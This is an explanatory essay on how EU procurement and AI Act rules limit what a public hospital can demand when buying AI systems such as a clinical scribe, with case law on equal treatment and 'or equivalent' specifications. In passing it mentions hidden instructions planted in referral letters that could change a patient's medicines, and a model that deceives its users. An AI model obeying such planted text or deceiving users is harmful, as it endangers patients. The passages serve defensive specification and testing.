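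This too is a performance clause. A bidder could supply its written incident procedure, the name of the person responsible and perhaps an anonymised report of an earlier case. If a bidder reports no earlier cases, that may be because its product is excellent or because it has not looked for incidents.

Reports of incidents at other sites are the most valuable part of the clause, because one hospital will see a rare fault only once or never. These incidents involve the same product, so the requirement to report them seems adequately linked to the purchase, but the supplier may have promised its other customers confidentiality. The hospital should penalise late or missing reports rather than the incidents themselves, because a supplier that loses money on each incident has a reason to classify incidents as minor.

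The supplier will never learn of most errors, because a doctor who sees a wrong dose in a draft corrects it and calls the next patient. The hospital therefore needs a button or form that lets staff report a bad note in a few seconds, and an obligation on the supplier alone will not create one.

### The EU's model clauses

A hospital can start from the model contractual clauses for AI published by a Commission-supported network of officials. The Public Buyers Community's *Procurement of AI* page offers them for "further piloting" after a peer review by experts. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and the other, called "light", is for systems outside that class that could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The clauses are voluntary and do not cover matters such as payment and liability, which the parties still have to settle elsewhere.

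Alex Wall compares the 2025 versions article by article in a guide for the Oregon State Bar. Both require the supplier to run a risk management system, document the product and log its operation automatically. The supplier must also make human oversight possible and achieve "appropriate" levels of accuracy and security. The high-risk version adds a quality management system with twelve components and a conformity assessment before delivery, and it lets the buyer audit the supplier at any time during the contract.

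The clauses on logging would replace much of the Lyon hospital's own draft, but the clauses on accuracy would not, because they leave the accuracy and security measures to two annexes that the parties have to fill in. The 10 notes in 1,000 and the 300 hostile documents would go in those annexes, so the hospital still has to do the hardest part itself. Wall also lists no article on notice before an ordinary model change, although a substantial modification requires updated documents and, in the high-risk version, a new assessment.

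The light version has no section on audits, so a hospital that uses it and wants to inspect the supplier's test records has to add the audit article from the high-risk version. Oddly, though, the light version requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions, while the high-risk version makes the equivalent article optional. Wall warns that even the light version may be "overkill" for many purchases. That seems right for a tool that drafts marketing text, but much less so for one that writes medical records.

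### Does a certificate prove that the product is safe?

AI suppliers increasingly advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, carry out internal audits and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on topics such as data, system life cycles and supplier relations. The organisation decides which controls apply and must justify leaving any out.

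ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of invented facts. A certified firm could sell an AI scribe that invents a fact in every twentieth note, provided that the firm had assessed the risk, decided how to treat it and kept the records. The certificate is evidence that the firm has a system for managing risk, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested the scribe.

The certificate is still useful, because a firm with no procedure for tracking faults is unlikely to comply with the clauses on model changes and incidents. The hospital should ask for it mainly at the selection stage, and must accept equivalent evidence there too. It should also check the certificate's scope, which may cover only one product or department. Even if the scribe firm is certified, the developer of the underlying language model may not be. Certification also costs money every year, so strictly requiring it could exclude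 a small firm with a better scribe.

IEEE 3119, published in 2025 by an international engineers' association, is written for the buyer instead. It describes how government bodies can purchase AI, from defining the problem to evaluating suppliers and products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Lyon could use it to organise its own work, and with it might have noticed sooner that it needed a clinician to design the test. Demanding it from bidders would have little point, since a scribe cannot comply with a standard on how to run a purchase.

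The hospital has no standard for testing the notes. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the measurement of classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. A clinical note can contain far more kinds of error than a classification can. A standard test method would save each hospital from inventing its own test and bidders from taking a different one for every tender, though it would still not set how many errors are acceptable. Until such a standard exists, a performance specification with a published test method is the most direct way to ask for a safe product.

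### What the proposed Public Procurement Act would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions* (9 September 2026), usually called the Public Procurement Act, would replace the 2014 directive and two related ones with a single regulation that applies directly in every member state.

The proposal's main change for a hospital like Lyon's is a minimum weight for quality. Quality criteria would count for at least 30% of the score, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts, according to the Commission's press release, reprinted in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). A buyer could depart from this minimum if it explained how it would secure quality by other means. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* confirms that buyers could still award on price alone where specifications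 or performance clauses sufficiently ensure quality. A hospital that put all its safety requirements into a strict specification might therefore be able to choose the cheapest scribe that met it.

The proposed 30% minimum weight for quality would do little for safety by itself. Under a common scoring formula, the cheapest offer gets all the points for price and the others get proportionally fewer. If price counts for 70 points, a scribe that costs 20% more than the cheapest loses almost 12 points, more than it could recover with a perfect score on a safety criterion worth 10. Under Northampton's weights, which gave cost 30 points, the same scribe would lose only 5. Northampton already gave quality twice the proposed minimum. In a July briefing on a leaked draft, Clifford Chance expected the rule to affect mainly smaller purchases.

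The 30% would not have to include safety either. Buyers would choose their own criteria, which could be environmental or social, or favour European suppliers. The environmental group Bellona complains in *The Commission Moves Away from Lowest Price, But What Counts as 'Quality'?* (2026) that the proposal "leaves almost everything optional" and that a bid could win its quality points on European preference alone. Bellona is worried about low-carbon products, but its objection applies equally to AI safety.

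The leaked draft, which accompanied the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, would also have required buyers to describe what they want in functional terms, meaning what the product must do. They could have cited standards only where a functional description was not enough or where EU law made the standard mandatory. Lyon's limit on invented facts is already functional, so it would have fitted this rule. Buyers can now name a particular make on two grounds, and the draft kept only one of them, that no other description is precise enough.

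A smaller change in the draft would let buyers refuse a manufacturer's technical file as proof when a bidder cannot obtain a test report in time. Buyers must currently accept the file in that case, but under the draft they "may" do so. A cautious hospital could then insist on independent testing, though this could also exclude every firm whose product no laboratory can test yet.

These details reflect the Commission's thinking in July, and the text changed over the summer before the final proposal. For example, Clifford Chance noted that the draft had no threshold below which a contract change is automatically acceptable. By September the proposal had one, set at 15% of the contract's initial value, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. This could make it easier for a buyer to accept a model update that raises the price slightly.

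The proposal would also let buyers negotiate in every procedure, which may help with AI safety more than the quality rule. Open tenders currently don't allow negotiation, so a hospital that doesn't know whether a limit of 10 faulty notes in 1,000 is achievable has to guess. If it sets the limit too low, it may get no valid offers, and if it sets it too high, the limit is worthless. In a negotiation, it could ask each bidder what a stricter limit would cost. As a safeguard against bargaining the limit away, the draft would have required buyers to state in advance which elements were not negotiable.

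Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text of the regulation. According to Clifford Chance, 17 member states want a directive instead, which would leave them more freedom. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027, according to the legislative file *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The regulation would apply two years after it enters into force. Even on that timetable, a hospital that signs a three-year scribe contract in early 2027 would probably prepare its next tender under the 2014 rules.

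## How far does equal treatment limit an AI safety requirement?

Article 18 of Directive 2014/24/EU obliges public buyers to treat firms equally and without discrimination, and to act transparently and proportionately. A demanding safety requirement can be lawful even if some bidders can't meet it, because the European Court of Justice does not treat equality as a right to qualify. Its rulings in disputes about buses, electricity, coffee, blood analysers, sewer pipes and a surgical robot set out which differences between bidders a buyer may create. A lawful requirement must apply to all bidders alike, be clear in advance, go no further than the purchase justifies, concern what the buyer is buying, and be something the buyer can check.

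### Buses that few firms could offer

In 1997 Helsinki invited tenders to run a city bus route. The lowest price would earn 86 points, and the quality of the buses up to 10. The city gave extra points for buses that emitted less than 2 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour or were quieter than 77 decibels. HKL, the city's own bus operator, won with 92.69 points. A private firm later called Concordia offered a slightly lower price but scored only 88.56, because it earned fewer points for its buses.

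Concordia argued that only HKL could in practice have offered buses that clean. Such buses had to run on natural gas, and Finland's only natural gas filling station could supply about 15 buses. HKL had ordered 11 of them shortly before the tender.

In *Concordia Bus Finland* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the environmental criteria Helsinki had used to award a bus contract. The court held that a buyer may award points for something like cleaner air if the criterion is linked to the subject matter of the contract, does not give the buyer an unrestricted choice, appears in the tender documents, and respects the general principles of EU law, particularly non-discrimination. Helsinki's limits were measurable, applied to every offer and concerned the buses that would drive the route. Equal treatment does not rule out a criterion merely because the winner is one of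 the few firms able to meet it, according to *Public authorities can take account of ecological considerations for tendering procedures*, a summary from EMTA, an association of transport authorities.

A hospital could therefore reward an AI scribe for an unusually low error rate even if only two suppliers achieve it. The ruling gives less support to a buyer who makes such a rate compulsory, because Concordia could still have won with dirtier buses by cutting its price. But Concordia had won another Helsinki route on which the city required gas-powered vehicles, and the judges counted this against its complaint. The Austrian government, relying on the Dundalk case, suggested that criteria go too far once they leave only one possible bidder, but the judges did not have to decide that.

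### Electricity that the buyer could not check

In 2001 the Austrian state invited tenders for electricity for its federal offices in Carinthia. Price counted for 55% of the score and renewable energy for 45%. The offices expected to use about 22.5 gigawatt-hours a year, and a bidder earned renewable points only for the renewable electricity it could supply to any customer beyond that amount. Bidders did not have to prove where their electricity came from, and the buyer admitted that it had no technical means of checking.

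In *EVN and Wienstrom*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2003) did not object to a public buyer giving renewable electricity a 45% weighting when it scored bids. The buyer also did not have to show that this criterion would increase the total amount of renewable electricity. By the same reasoning, a hospital would not have to prove that its safety requirement makes the AI industry safer.

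The criterion failed on two other grounds. A buyer that neither intends nor is able to verify what bidders tell it infringes equal treatment, because it cannot compare the offers objectively. A careful bidder then loses to one that exaggerates. Verifiability is therefore a legal requirement as well as good practice, and for AI it may be the hardest requirement to meet. A criterion such as "the model does not deceive its users" would probably fail unless the buyer also said how it would check this.

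The criterion's other fault was that it had no link to the subject matter of the contract, because the extra electricity would go to other customers. It also favoured large producers over smaller ones that could fully supply the offices. A hospital that gave points for the size of a developer's safety research team would probably make the same mistake, because team size is weak evidence about the scribe itself and the largest developers would always score highest on it.

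If a review body annuls an award criterion, the buyer must cancel the tender rather than continue without the criterion. A firm may challenge a discriminatory specification without submitting an offer. But the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in a 2004 case about executive jets that a national court may refuse to hear the challenge if the firm did not bid and complained only after the award.

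### Coffee and the supplier's general conduct

In 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland sought a supplier of coffee machines and their ingredients for a contract worth about €760,000. The coffee and tea had to carry two Dutch labels, EKO for organic farming and Max Havelaar for fair trade. Bids could earn up to 15 points if other ingredients, such as sugar and milk, carried these labels. Suppliers also had to meet "criteria of sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business" and explain how they did so. The European Commission took the Netherlands to court over all three provisions.

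In *European Commission v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a province could ask for organic coffee, but should have written out the criteria behind the label and accepted other proof that the coffee met them. The province had told bidders in a later notice that it would accept equivalent labels, but this came too late, because firms use the original documents to decide whether to bid, and later answers cannot change the essential terms. The 2014 directive has since made it easier to require a label, but a buyer still should not rely on its answers to bidders' questions to fix a faulty specification.

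The judges accepted fair trade as a possible award criterion, although it does not change the coffee itself. An award criterion need not concern a product's physical substance, and this one covered only the ingredients the province was buying, not everything the supplier bought. A compulsory fair trade requirement, however, belonged among the contract performance clauses, because it concerned the terms on which the supplier obtained the coffee.

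The demand for socially responsible business failed altogether. The province had made it a condition of taking part, but the directive's exhaustive list of what a buyer could examine at that stage did not include it. It was also too vague. Transparency requires that all reasonably informed bidders exercising ordinary care understand a requirement in the same way, and here they could not know what they had to show.

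### How closely may a buyer describe the product?

Buyers have some discretion over their technical specifications but must objectively justify the level of detail, according to the Ministry of Justice of Georgia's summary of *Roche Lietuva*, which the Court decided in October 2018. Mondaq's *European Court clarifies use of technical specifications in healthcare tenders* summarises the dispute. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, described the diagnostic equipment it wanted in such detail that, according to the pharmaceutical company Roche, only certain manufacturers' products fitted the description. The ruling applies the proportionality test to the wording of specifications. The law firm Bevan Brittan notes that the judges applied proportionality in a particular way because public health was at stake, and advises caution in other sectors. A tax office buying a chatbot should therefore probably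 expect less discretion than a hospital buying an AI scribe.

The judges have good reason to be suspicious of detailed specifications. According to Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU rules on tender shaping practices in the medical device sector*, some hospitals tailor theirs to suppliers they already prefer.

Two recent rulings are stricter. Fluvius, a Belgian network operator, required sewer pipes of vitrified clay for wastewater and concrete for rainwater. It accepted other materials only in specific technical circumstances (Taylor Wessing, 2026), and DYKA, which makes plastic pipes, sued. In *DYKA Plastics*, decided in January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that buyers may write specifications only in the ways the directive lists (Beale & Co). A buyer who prescribes a material must add "or equivalent" unless the purpose of the contract makes that material essential. According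 to the Dutch firm De Clercq, this exception applies "only if there is truly no alternative". The Court also held that a buyer who breaks these rules and thereby excludes a firm or product breaches its duty to give bidders equal access.

The other case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sof Medica S.A. gegen Spitalul Clinic Judeţean de Urgenţă Cluj-Napoca* (2026). In February 2024, a hospital in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, invited tenders for a surgical robot worth about €5 million. Its market research had found two types with similar functions, one with its arms joined together and the other with each arm on its own module. The hospital asked for a mobile, modular robot with at least four independent arms and, as Mason Hayes & Curran point out, did not say it would accept equivalents. Sof Medica, which sells the joined type, could not compete.

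The Court decided in April 2026 that a buyer need not publish its reasons for each specification, according to De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice confirms and clarifies the principles*. But the Romanian court has to check whether the hospital needed separate arms, given its operating rooms and how its surgeons work. If the hospital merely preferred that type of robot, it should have allowed equivalents. The hospital had found at least three manufacturers of modular robots, so some competition is apparently not enough to justify a narrow description.

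Helsinki fared better because its emission limits specified a result that any engine could in principle achieve, while Fluvius and the Romanian hospital specified how the product had to be made. After *DYKA Plastics*, Helsinki would probably find it harder to defend requiring gas-powered buses on one route.

### Five possible AI requirements

None of these rulings concerns AI, so the answers below are inferred from them, some more firmly than others. Suppose again that the hospital in Lyon is buying an AI scribe.

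The hospital sets a maximum failure rate on a disclosed test. This is lawful and the safest of the five answers. Article 42 expressly allows performance requirements, and the rate needs no "or equivalent" because any product that achieves it passes. The hospital can probably keep most of the test consultations secret, since transparency requires bidders to understand the requirement in the same way, not to see the consultations. Proportionality means the hospital should have a reason for choosing 1% rather than 0.1%, such as the error rate in notes that its doctors type themselves. The test can still discriminate if the hospital builds it around one product, for instance by using recordings from its present supplier's microphones. If the hospital takes its test from an outside organisation, it would be wise to accept equivalent tests or set out the whole method in the tender.

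A buyer that asks for a certificate to a named standard, such as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, must add "or equivalent". The words must be in the original documents, given what happened to North Holland's notice. According to Anthony Collins, it is unsettled whether a buyer must repeat them after every standard or can state once that it accepts equivalents, so a cautious buyer repeats them. In the coffee case, the judges limited specifications to the characteristics of products and how firms make, package or use them. A certificate for a firm's management system describes the firm, so it fits better at the selection stage, but a certificate for the scribe itself could go in the specification.

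If the hospital accepts only an evaluation by one named national institute, the requirement is probably unlawful. It is close to Dundalk's demand for an Irish certificate, and Article 44 requires buyers to accept reports from equivalent testing bodies. Adding "or equivalent" probably makes the clause lawful, but a small supplier may still have no way to comply if the institute chooses which models it tests and no other body does comparable work. The hospital could avoid this problem by paying the institute to test every bidder's product in the same way and at the same time. The institute would then be the hospital's own examiner, and no firm would need its approval before bidding. The six rulings don't seem to prevent this, although none of them deals with it directly.

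A requirement to publish a safety policy covering all the supplier's models would probably fail, because the policy would govern products the hospital is not buying, much as Austria's criterion counted electricity supplied to other customers. A bare requirement to "have a safety policy" would also be as vague as North Holland's demand for responsible business. Under recital 97 of the 2014 directive, buyers may not require bidders to have a particular social or environmental responsibility policy, because general corporate policy has no link to the purchase. An AI safety policy is arguably different, since it may affect how the purchased model behaves, but that argument supports only the part of the policy that applies to that model. Moving the requirement into a performance clause would not help, because those clauses must also be linked to the subject matter of the contract.

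A narrower version is much more likely to be allowed. The hospital could require the supplier to publish how the developer tested the particular model behind the scribe, what it found and how it responded. It should not matter that the developer sells the same model to thousands of other customers. The criterion in the coffee case benefited farmers, and the one in the Helsinki case benefited everyone who breathed the city's air. The same reasoning supports the supplier's duty to report incidents at other hospitals.

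Finally, the hospital could prescribe the model's design or training method. The directive allows specifications about how a product is made if they are linked to the subject matter and proportionate to the contract's value and aims. But since *DYKA Plastics* and *Sof Medica*, a buyer who prescribes one technical solution usually has to accept others that do the same job. Suppose Lyon required "constitutional AI", a training method associated with the developer Anthropic, in which a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles. That requirement would favour one developer's process, and without "or equivalent" it would almost certainly be unlawful. Even with those words, the hospital would have to say what the method is supposed to achieve and be able to check whether a bidder had used it, which it could hardly do when a company several contracts away trained the model.

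Some design requirements follow from a real need. If its network has no outside connection, the hospital can require software that runs on its own computers. If it only wants to keep control of patients' data, it should state that as the requirement and consider a supplier whose cloud service protects the data equally well.

### What is "equivalent" when nobody agrees how to measure safety?

AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike the strength of a pipe. If a tender names only a certificate or a training method, nobody can judge whether a substitute is equivalent.

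The most workable approach is for the buyer to state the purpose of any safeguard it names. Suppose Lyon asks for a filter that removes hidden instructions from referral letters before the model reads them, "or equivalent". One bidder has no filter, but its model cannot change a prescription until a doctor confirms the change. The two safeguards work differently, but they can be compared if the stated purpose is that no hidden instruction may change a patient's medicines. If the purpose also includes keeping false statements out of the draft note, the confirmation step is not equivalent, because it only controls changes to prescriptions.

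A buyer can also have to decide whether a bidder's evidence is equivalent to what it asked for. If the Lyon hospital requires a test on 300 hostile documents with no failures, a report of no failures on 100 different documents is weaker evidence. At 95% confidence, it supports only a failure rate below about 3%, while the hospital's test would support one below about 1%. The hospital would also have to judge whether the bidder's documents were as difficult as its own, which it couldn't do with a formula. Having every bidder take the same test would often be simpler.

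Recital 74 of the directive, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Sof Medica*, leaves it to the bidder to prove equivalence, so an unresolved doubt counts against the bidder. This protects patients but favours established firms, because a new supplier with an unusual method has to pay for a comparison that its rivals do not need.

The buyer must also judge every bidder's evidence by the same standard. It should be able to explain a rejection, since a hospital that says only that it was not convinced risks a challenge. An earlier directive, in force at the time of the coffee case, explicitly required buyers to be able to give a reason for finding that two solutions are not equivalent.

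### Do the limits block ambitious requirements?

The argument that equal treatment limits safety requirements starts with the buyer's incentives. Sanchez-Graells argues in *Procurement tools for AI regulation by contract* that strict minimum requirements are unlikely to work because buyers avoid them. If no supplier can or will meet the minimum, the buyer has to cancel the tender and start again. The buyer might also be sued, so a hospital that needs an AI scribe by September has little reason to test the limits set in *Concordia Bus*.

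The rules also exclude some of the most ambitious requirements. People who worry about advanced AI often want developers to follow safe practices across their whole business, including for models they haven't released. But requirements must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. If a dangerous model in the developer's laboratory has nothing to do with the scribe, a public buyer can't use the purchase to influence that model, however serious the danger. Buyers also can't demand qualities that researchers cannot yet measure, even if those qualities matter most, because requirements must be verifiable.

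However, the rules also make buyers work out what they need. If a hospital that starts by prescribing a training method is asked why, it will probably find that it wants fewer invented facts or better resistance to hidden instructions, and it can set a numerical target for either. De Bandt recommend that buyers document why each restrictive requirement is necessary before publishing a tender. This is useful even if nobody sues, because a requirement that no one in the hospital can explain is unlikely to protect patients.

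The limits also protect against false safety claims, because a buyer who has to consider equivalents is harder to persuade that only one design is safe. A supplier that advises a hospital before the tender has a strong incentive to make that claim about its own design. Sanchez-Graells warns that a claim to be the only possible supplier can even lead to a contract negotiated without advertising, although the legal tests for this are in principle strict.

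The second view is more convincing for requirements that protect the people a public body serves. The rulings allow Lyon to require a very low failure rate, give safety a heavy weight in the scoring and attach strict duties to the contract. They also allow it to seek some wider benefits, as long as these come through the product that the hospital buys. The first view is right about a government that hopes to use its purchases to govern everything a developer does. That government would need a law, because better drafting would not solve the problem.

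## Can a public buyer demand more than the EU AI Act does?

A tender can comply with procurement law and still conflict with product law. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets common rules for AI across the Union, partly so that suppliers can sell a compliant system in every member state. Under its first recital, member states may not restrict the marketing or use of AI systems unless the act authorises them to. Much of EU law treats a public hospital as part of the state, so a hospital that rejects a compliant system because it wants a safer one may be restricting the market illegally, or may only be acting as a demanding customer.

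The act does not settle whether a public buyer can demand more than it requires. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* (Karathanasis, 2025) points out that the act has no section on procurement. The act lets member states go further than its own rules in a few areas, such as protecting workers whose employers use AI, which suggests that they usually cannot do so elsewhere. But those exceptions concern legislation, so the same limit may not apply to tenders.

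### What the act requires, and of whom

The Act's heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is stand-alone systems in fields such as recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services, including software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The second is AI in products that existing EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, such as some medical devices.

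The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, has much the same duties as a supplier under the EU's model clauses. It must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, ensure "appropriate" accuracy and security, and control the quality of the training data. It then has the system assessed and applies the CE marking. For most stand-alone systems, providers do the assessment themselves.

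A public body that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Before using most stand-alone high-risk systems, it must also assess how they could affect people's fundamental rights. Karathanasis argues that public buyers should use this assessment when setting the tender's requirements. An authority buying facial recognition, for example, might find a risk of discrimination and require accuracy across demographic groups.

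Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, have separate duties on documentation, transparency and copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. All these developers must give certain information to firms that build products on their models, but not to a hospital that buys those products. The models themselves carry no CE marking.

An AI scribe like the one Lyon wants may not count as high-risk under the act. If it is a medical device in the lowest risk class, no outside body has to assess it, so the act adds little to what device law already requires.

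### The dates and the missing standards

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also describes a mechanism in the Omnibus for easing the duties on products covered by other safety laws, so the duties on AI in medical devices may change again.

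The delay is meant to give the European standards bodies time to finish the harmonised standards. These matter because the act gives no figure for "appropriate" accuracy. As with toys, authorities would have to presume that a system built to the standards complies. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the present dates. The adopted law fixes the dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are late.

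The standards bodies were still working on the standards in late November 2026. That month the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that standards will help public buyers much, and has warned that commercial interests may capture the bodies that write them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, worries about nearly the opposite, that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but sees the Omnibus as little more than a way to gain time.

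Other parts of the act already apply. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, got enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 but can use them only once each country has set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Older systems that generate synthetic text, sound or images have had to meet the act's transparency rules since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

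For now, a hospital that wants the high-risk safeguards has to put them in its contract. A three-year contract signed in early 2027 would still be running when both new dates arrive. It could require the supplier to keep logs and allow human oversight from the first day, which will soon be legal requirements anyway. The legislators postponed the legal obligation without forbidding customers to ask for the same things sooner, so such a contract would be allowed even if a supplier objected that the delay was deliberate.

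### The sutures in Heraklion

The leading case on buyers and CE-marked products arose from a 2003 tender for surgical sutures by the Venizeleio-Pananeio hospital in Heraklion, Crete. The hospital required the CE marking and compliance with the European Pharmacopoeia, a set of common quality standards, and would choose the lowest bid. A firm called Medipac offered sutures that met both conditions, but the hospital rejected them as technically unsuitable.

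In her November 2006 opinion advising the judges, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston distinguished two situations, as Agence Europe's *EC marking protects products from summary exclusion from tendering procedures* (2006) reported. If no EU law sets common safety standards for a product, a hospital with a genuine health concern has some discretion, provided it treats bidders equally. If such a law exists, a hospital that rejects CE-marked goods as unsafe is disputing either their assessment or the standard behind it, and the law has its own procedure for such disputes.

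The Court of Justice of the European Union followed the same reasoning in *Medipac-Kazantzidis AE v Venizeleio-Pananeio* (2007). As a public body, the hospital in Heraklion had to presume that CE-marked sutures met the legal safety requirements. If it had doubts, it had to inform the competent national authority. The authority could then check the sutures itself and, if necessary, take them off the market and notify the Commission, which would review the decision. This procedure is slow, but if the sutures are dangerous, it can protect patients in every hospital, whereas rejecting the tender protects only patients in Heraklion.

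The trade journal Clinica overstated the ruling in its headline, *Purchasers have "no right to make judgements" on CE marking*. The hospital also lost because it had rejected the sutures for a reason that was not in its tender, which breached equal treatment and transparency. Austria had argued in the case that a buyer may set quality requirements above the EU minimum. The judges did not reject that argument, but said nothing in the file showed that this hospital had set any such requirements.

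Other Greek hospitals did the same as Heraklion. Agence Europe (2009) reported that on 19 March 2009, in case C-489/06, the Court found that Greece had broken EU law because its hospitals had rejected CE-marked devices without using the procedure in the medical devices directive. A state can therefore be held responsible for its hospitals' purchasing practices.

*Commission v Germany* (C-100/13), decided in October 2014, was about national rules rather than tenders. Germany required national approval for certain building products that already carried the CE marking, including pipe seals and mineral wool insulation. It argued that the European standards left out properties that mattered for building safety. The court ruled that a country that finds a harmonised standard incomplete must challenge it through the EU's procedures and may not add its own requirements.

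This could matter for AI because the first standards will probably have gaps. If they don't adequately cover instructions hidden in documents, for example, France could not respond by requiring a French safety mark on every CE-marked system. A tender that demanded such a mark would have the same problem, as well as the one Dundalk had with its Irish certificate.

### Is the buyer a regulator or a customer?

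In 2012 a Swedish government inquiry asked whether public buyers may require more than EU law does, and received conflicting answers. Hettne (2012), in *Legal Analysis of the Possibilities of Imposing Requirements in Public Procurement*, argued that a public buyer, as part of the state, must respect the compromises in EU legislation. Where the EU has fully harmonised the rules for a product, the legislators have already weighed safety against trade, and a public buyer such as a hospital may not weigh them again. Where EU law sets only a minimum, or nothing, the buyer may ask for more if it treats firms alike, pursues a recognised public interest and goes no further than necessary.

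Hettne was more relaxed about award criteria. A hospital may perhaps give extra points to a product that exceeds a harmonised standard, because one that only meets the standard can still win on price. But the criterion must not amount to a specification, as it might if it carried so much weight that a product that only met the standard could not win.

A requirement that goes beyond the Act may be unlawful even if the buyer gives it another purpose. Sweden banned exports of dental fillings that contained mercury, partly to protect the environment. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the ban was unlawful for CE-marked fillings, because the EU's medical devices directive was meant to let such products move freely.

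Peter Kunzlik of City University London disagreed with Hettne, distinguishing decisions about what to buy from decisions about who may compete. A Spanish health authority had required bidders for home breathing treatment to have an office in the provincial capital before they submitted an offer. That restricted access to the contract without improving the treatment, so the Court demanded a justification. A hospital that asks for a better product, by contrast, is defining what it wants to buy. Kunzlik pointed out that the judges in the Austrian electricity case never asked whether the renewable energy criterion would achieve its aim, as they would have with a trade restriction. He added that if buyers could not ask for more than the legal minimum, innovative firms would lose the benefit of making better products.

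Roberto Caranta of the University of Turin took a similar view. He thought the Greek hospital's mistake was to ask for a harmonised standard and then exclude a product that met it. He also noted that the EU had told public buyers to purchase cleaner vehicles and more efficient office equipment, and he saw no reason for them to wait for such instructions before doing the same with other products.

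Kunzlik and Caranta seem right about *Medipac*, since the judges expressly noted that the hospital had set no higher requirement. But Kunzlik also saw a threat to his position in the draft of the present procurement directive, which said that buyers must act in a "proportionate" way. He warned that opponents would use the word to challenge what buyers choose. The word remained in Article 18 of the final directive, and in *Roche Lietuva* the Court applied proportionality to a clinic's detailed specifications.

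But that ruling does little to help Hettne. Blood analysers and surgical robots are medical devices and need the CE marking, just as sutures do. Yet in *Roche Lietuva* and *Sof Medica*, the judges asked whether the hospital could justify its detailed requirements, and did not treat device law as a limit on what the hospital could demand. This is only indirect evidence, and no court has ruled on whether a public buyer may demand more than the AI Act does. The answer probably depends on what the buyer is asking for.

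### Doubting a certified system

Suppose that in late 2028 the hospital in Lyon invites tenders for software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The cheapest product has the CE marking and meets the specification, but a doctor has heard that it performed badly elsewhere, and the hospital wants to reject it as unsafe. Under *Medipac*, the hospital most likely could not do this and would have to take its doubts to the market surveillance authority. That would be of little use if the authority has no staff who understand the software.

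The software differs from the sutures in one way. Under the AI Act, a public body that already uses a high-risk system and has reason to think it dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. A court might therefore let the hospital delay the award while the authority investigates, since it would make little sense to require the hospital to buy software that it would then have to switch off.

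The hospital could also object that the CE marking proves less for AI than for sutures, because the provider has often assessed its own product against loosely worded requirements. This criticism of the law is fair, but it would probably fail as a defence in court, because a buyer has to accept the marking even if it doubts the assessment was thorough. The hospital would do better to decide what performance it needs before it publishes the tender.

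### Asking for performance that suits the hospital

Lyon could require that the software rank no more than 1 in 200 urgent patients (an invented figure) as able to wait, in a test on records of its own patients. A requirement of this kind is much easier to defend. The AI Act requires accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose. A product can achieve that in general and still do badly with Lyon's patients, who may be older than those in the training data or describe their symptoms differently. The hospital would be stating what it needs without disputing the CE marking.

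According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the Romanian hospital in *Sof Medica* defended its choice of robot along these lines, citing its operating theatres and its wish to switch quickly between ordinary keyhole surgery and robotic surgery. The duty to assess fundamental rights also supports Lyon's case. Requiring a hospital to identify risks to particular groups of patients before it uses a system would achieve little if the hospital could not then ask suppliers to reduce those risks.

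The hospital should ask for the result of a test on local records, which would provide information that the CE marking does not. A second audit of the provider's risk management would look much like Germany's additional approval, because the marking already covers risk management.

Better standards could reduce this freedom. If a harmonised standard one day sets a test and a maximum error rate for emergency software, a hospital that demands half that rate will seem to dispute the standard. The hospital would need to explain how its patients or working methods differ. If it simply wants the safest product available, it could accept every system that meets the standard and give extra points for fewer errors, which even Hettne might allow.

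### Buying a system that the act barely regulates

An AI scribe outside the high-risk category will have no CE marking under the AI Act, even after 2028, so Lyon's limit on invented facts would not contradict any assessment made under the Act. On Hettne's analysis, where the EU has not harmonised the rules, the hospital would only have to satisfy the general principles of equal treatment and proportionality.

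For a single purchase, a supplier seems to have a weak case for arguing that the legislators left such systems almost unregulated on purpose and that a public body may not reverse their decision. The Commission has supported model contract clauses for AI outside the high-risk category, which would make little sense if buyers could not ask for anything beyond the act.

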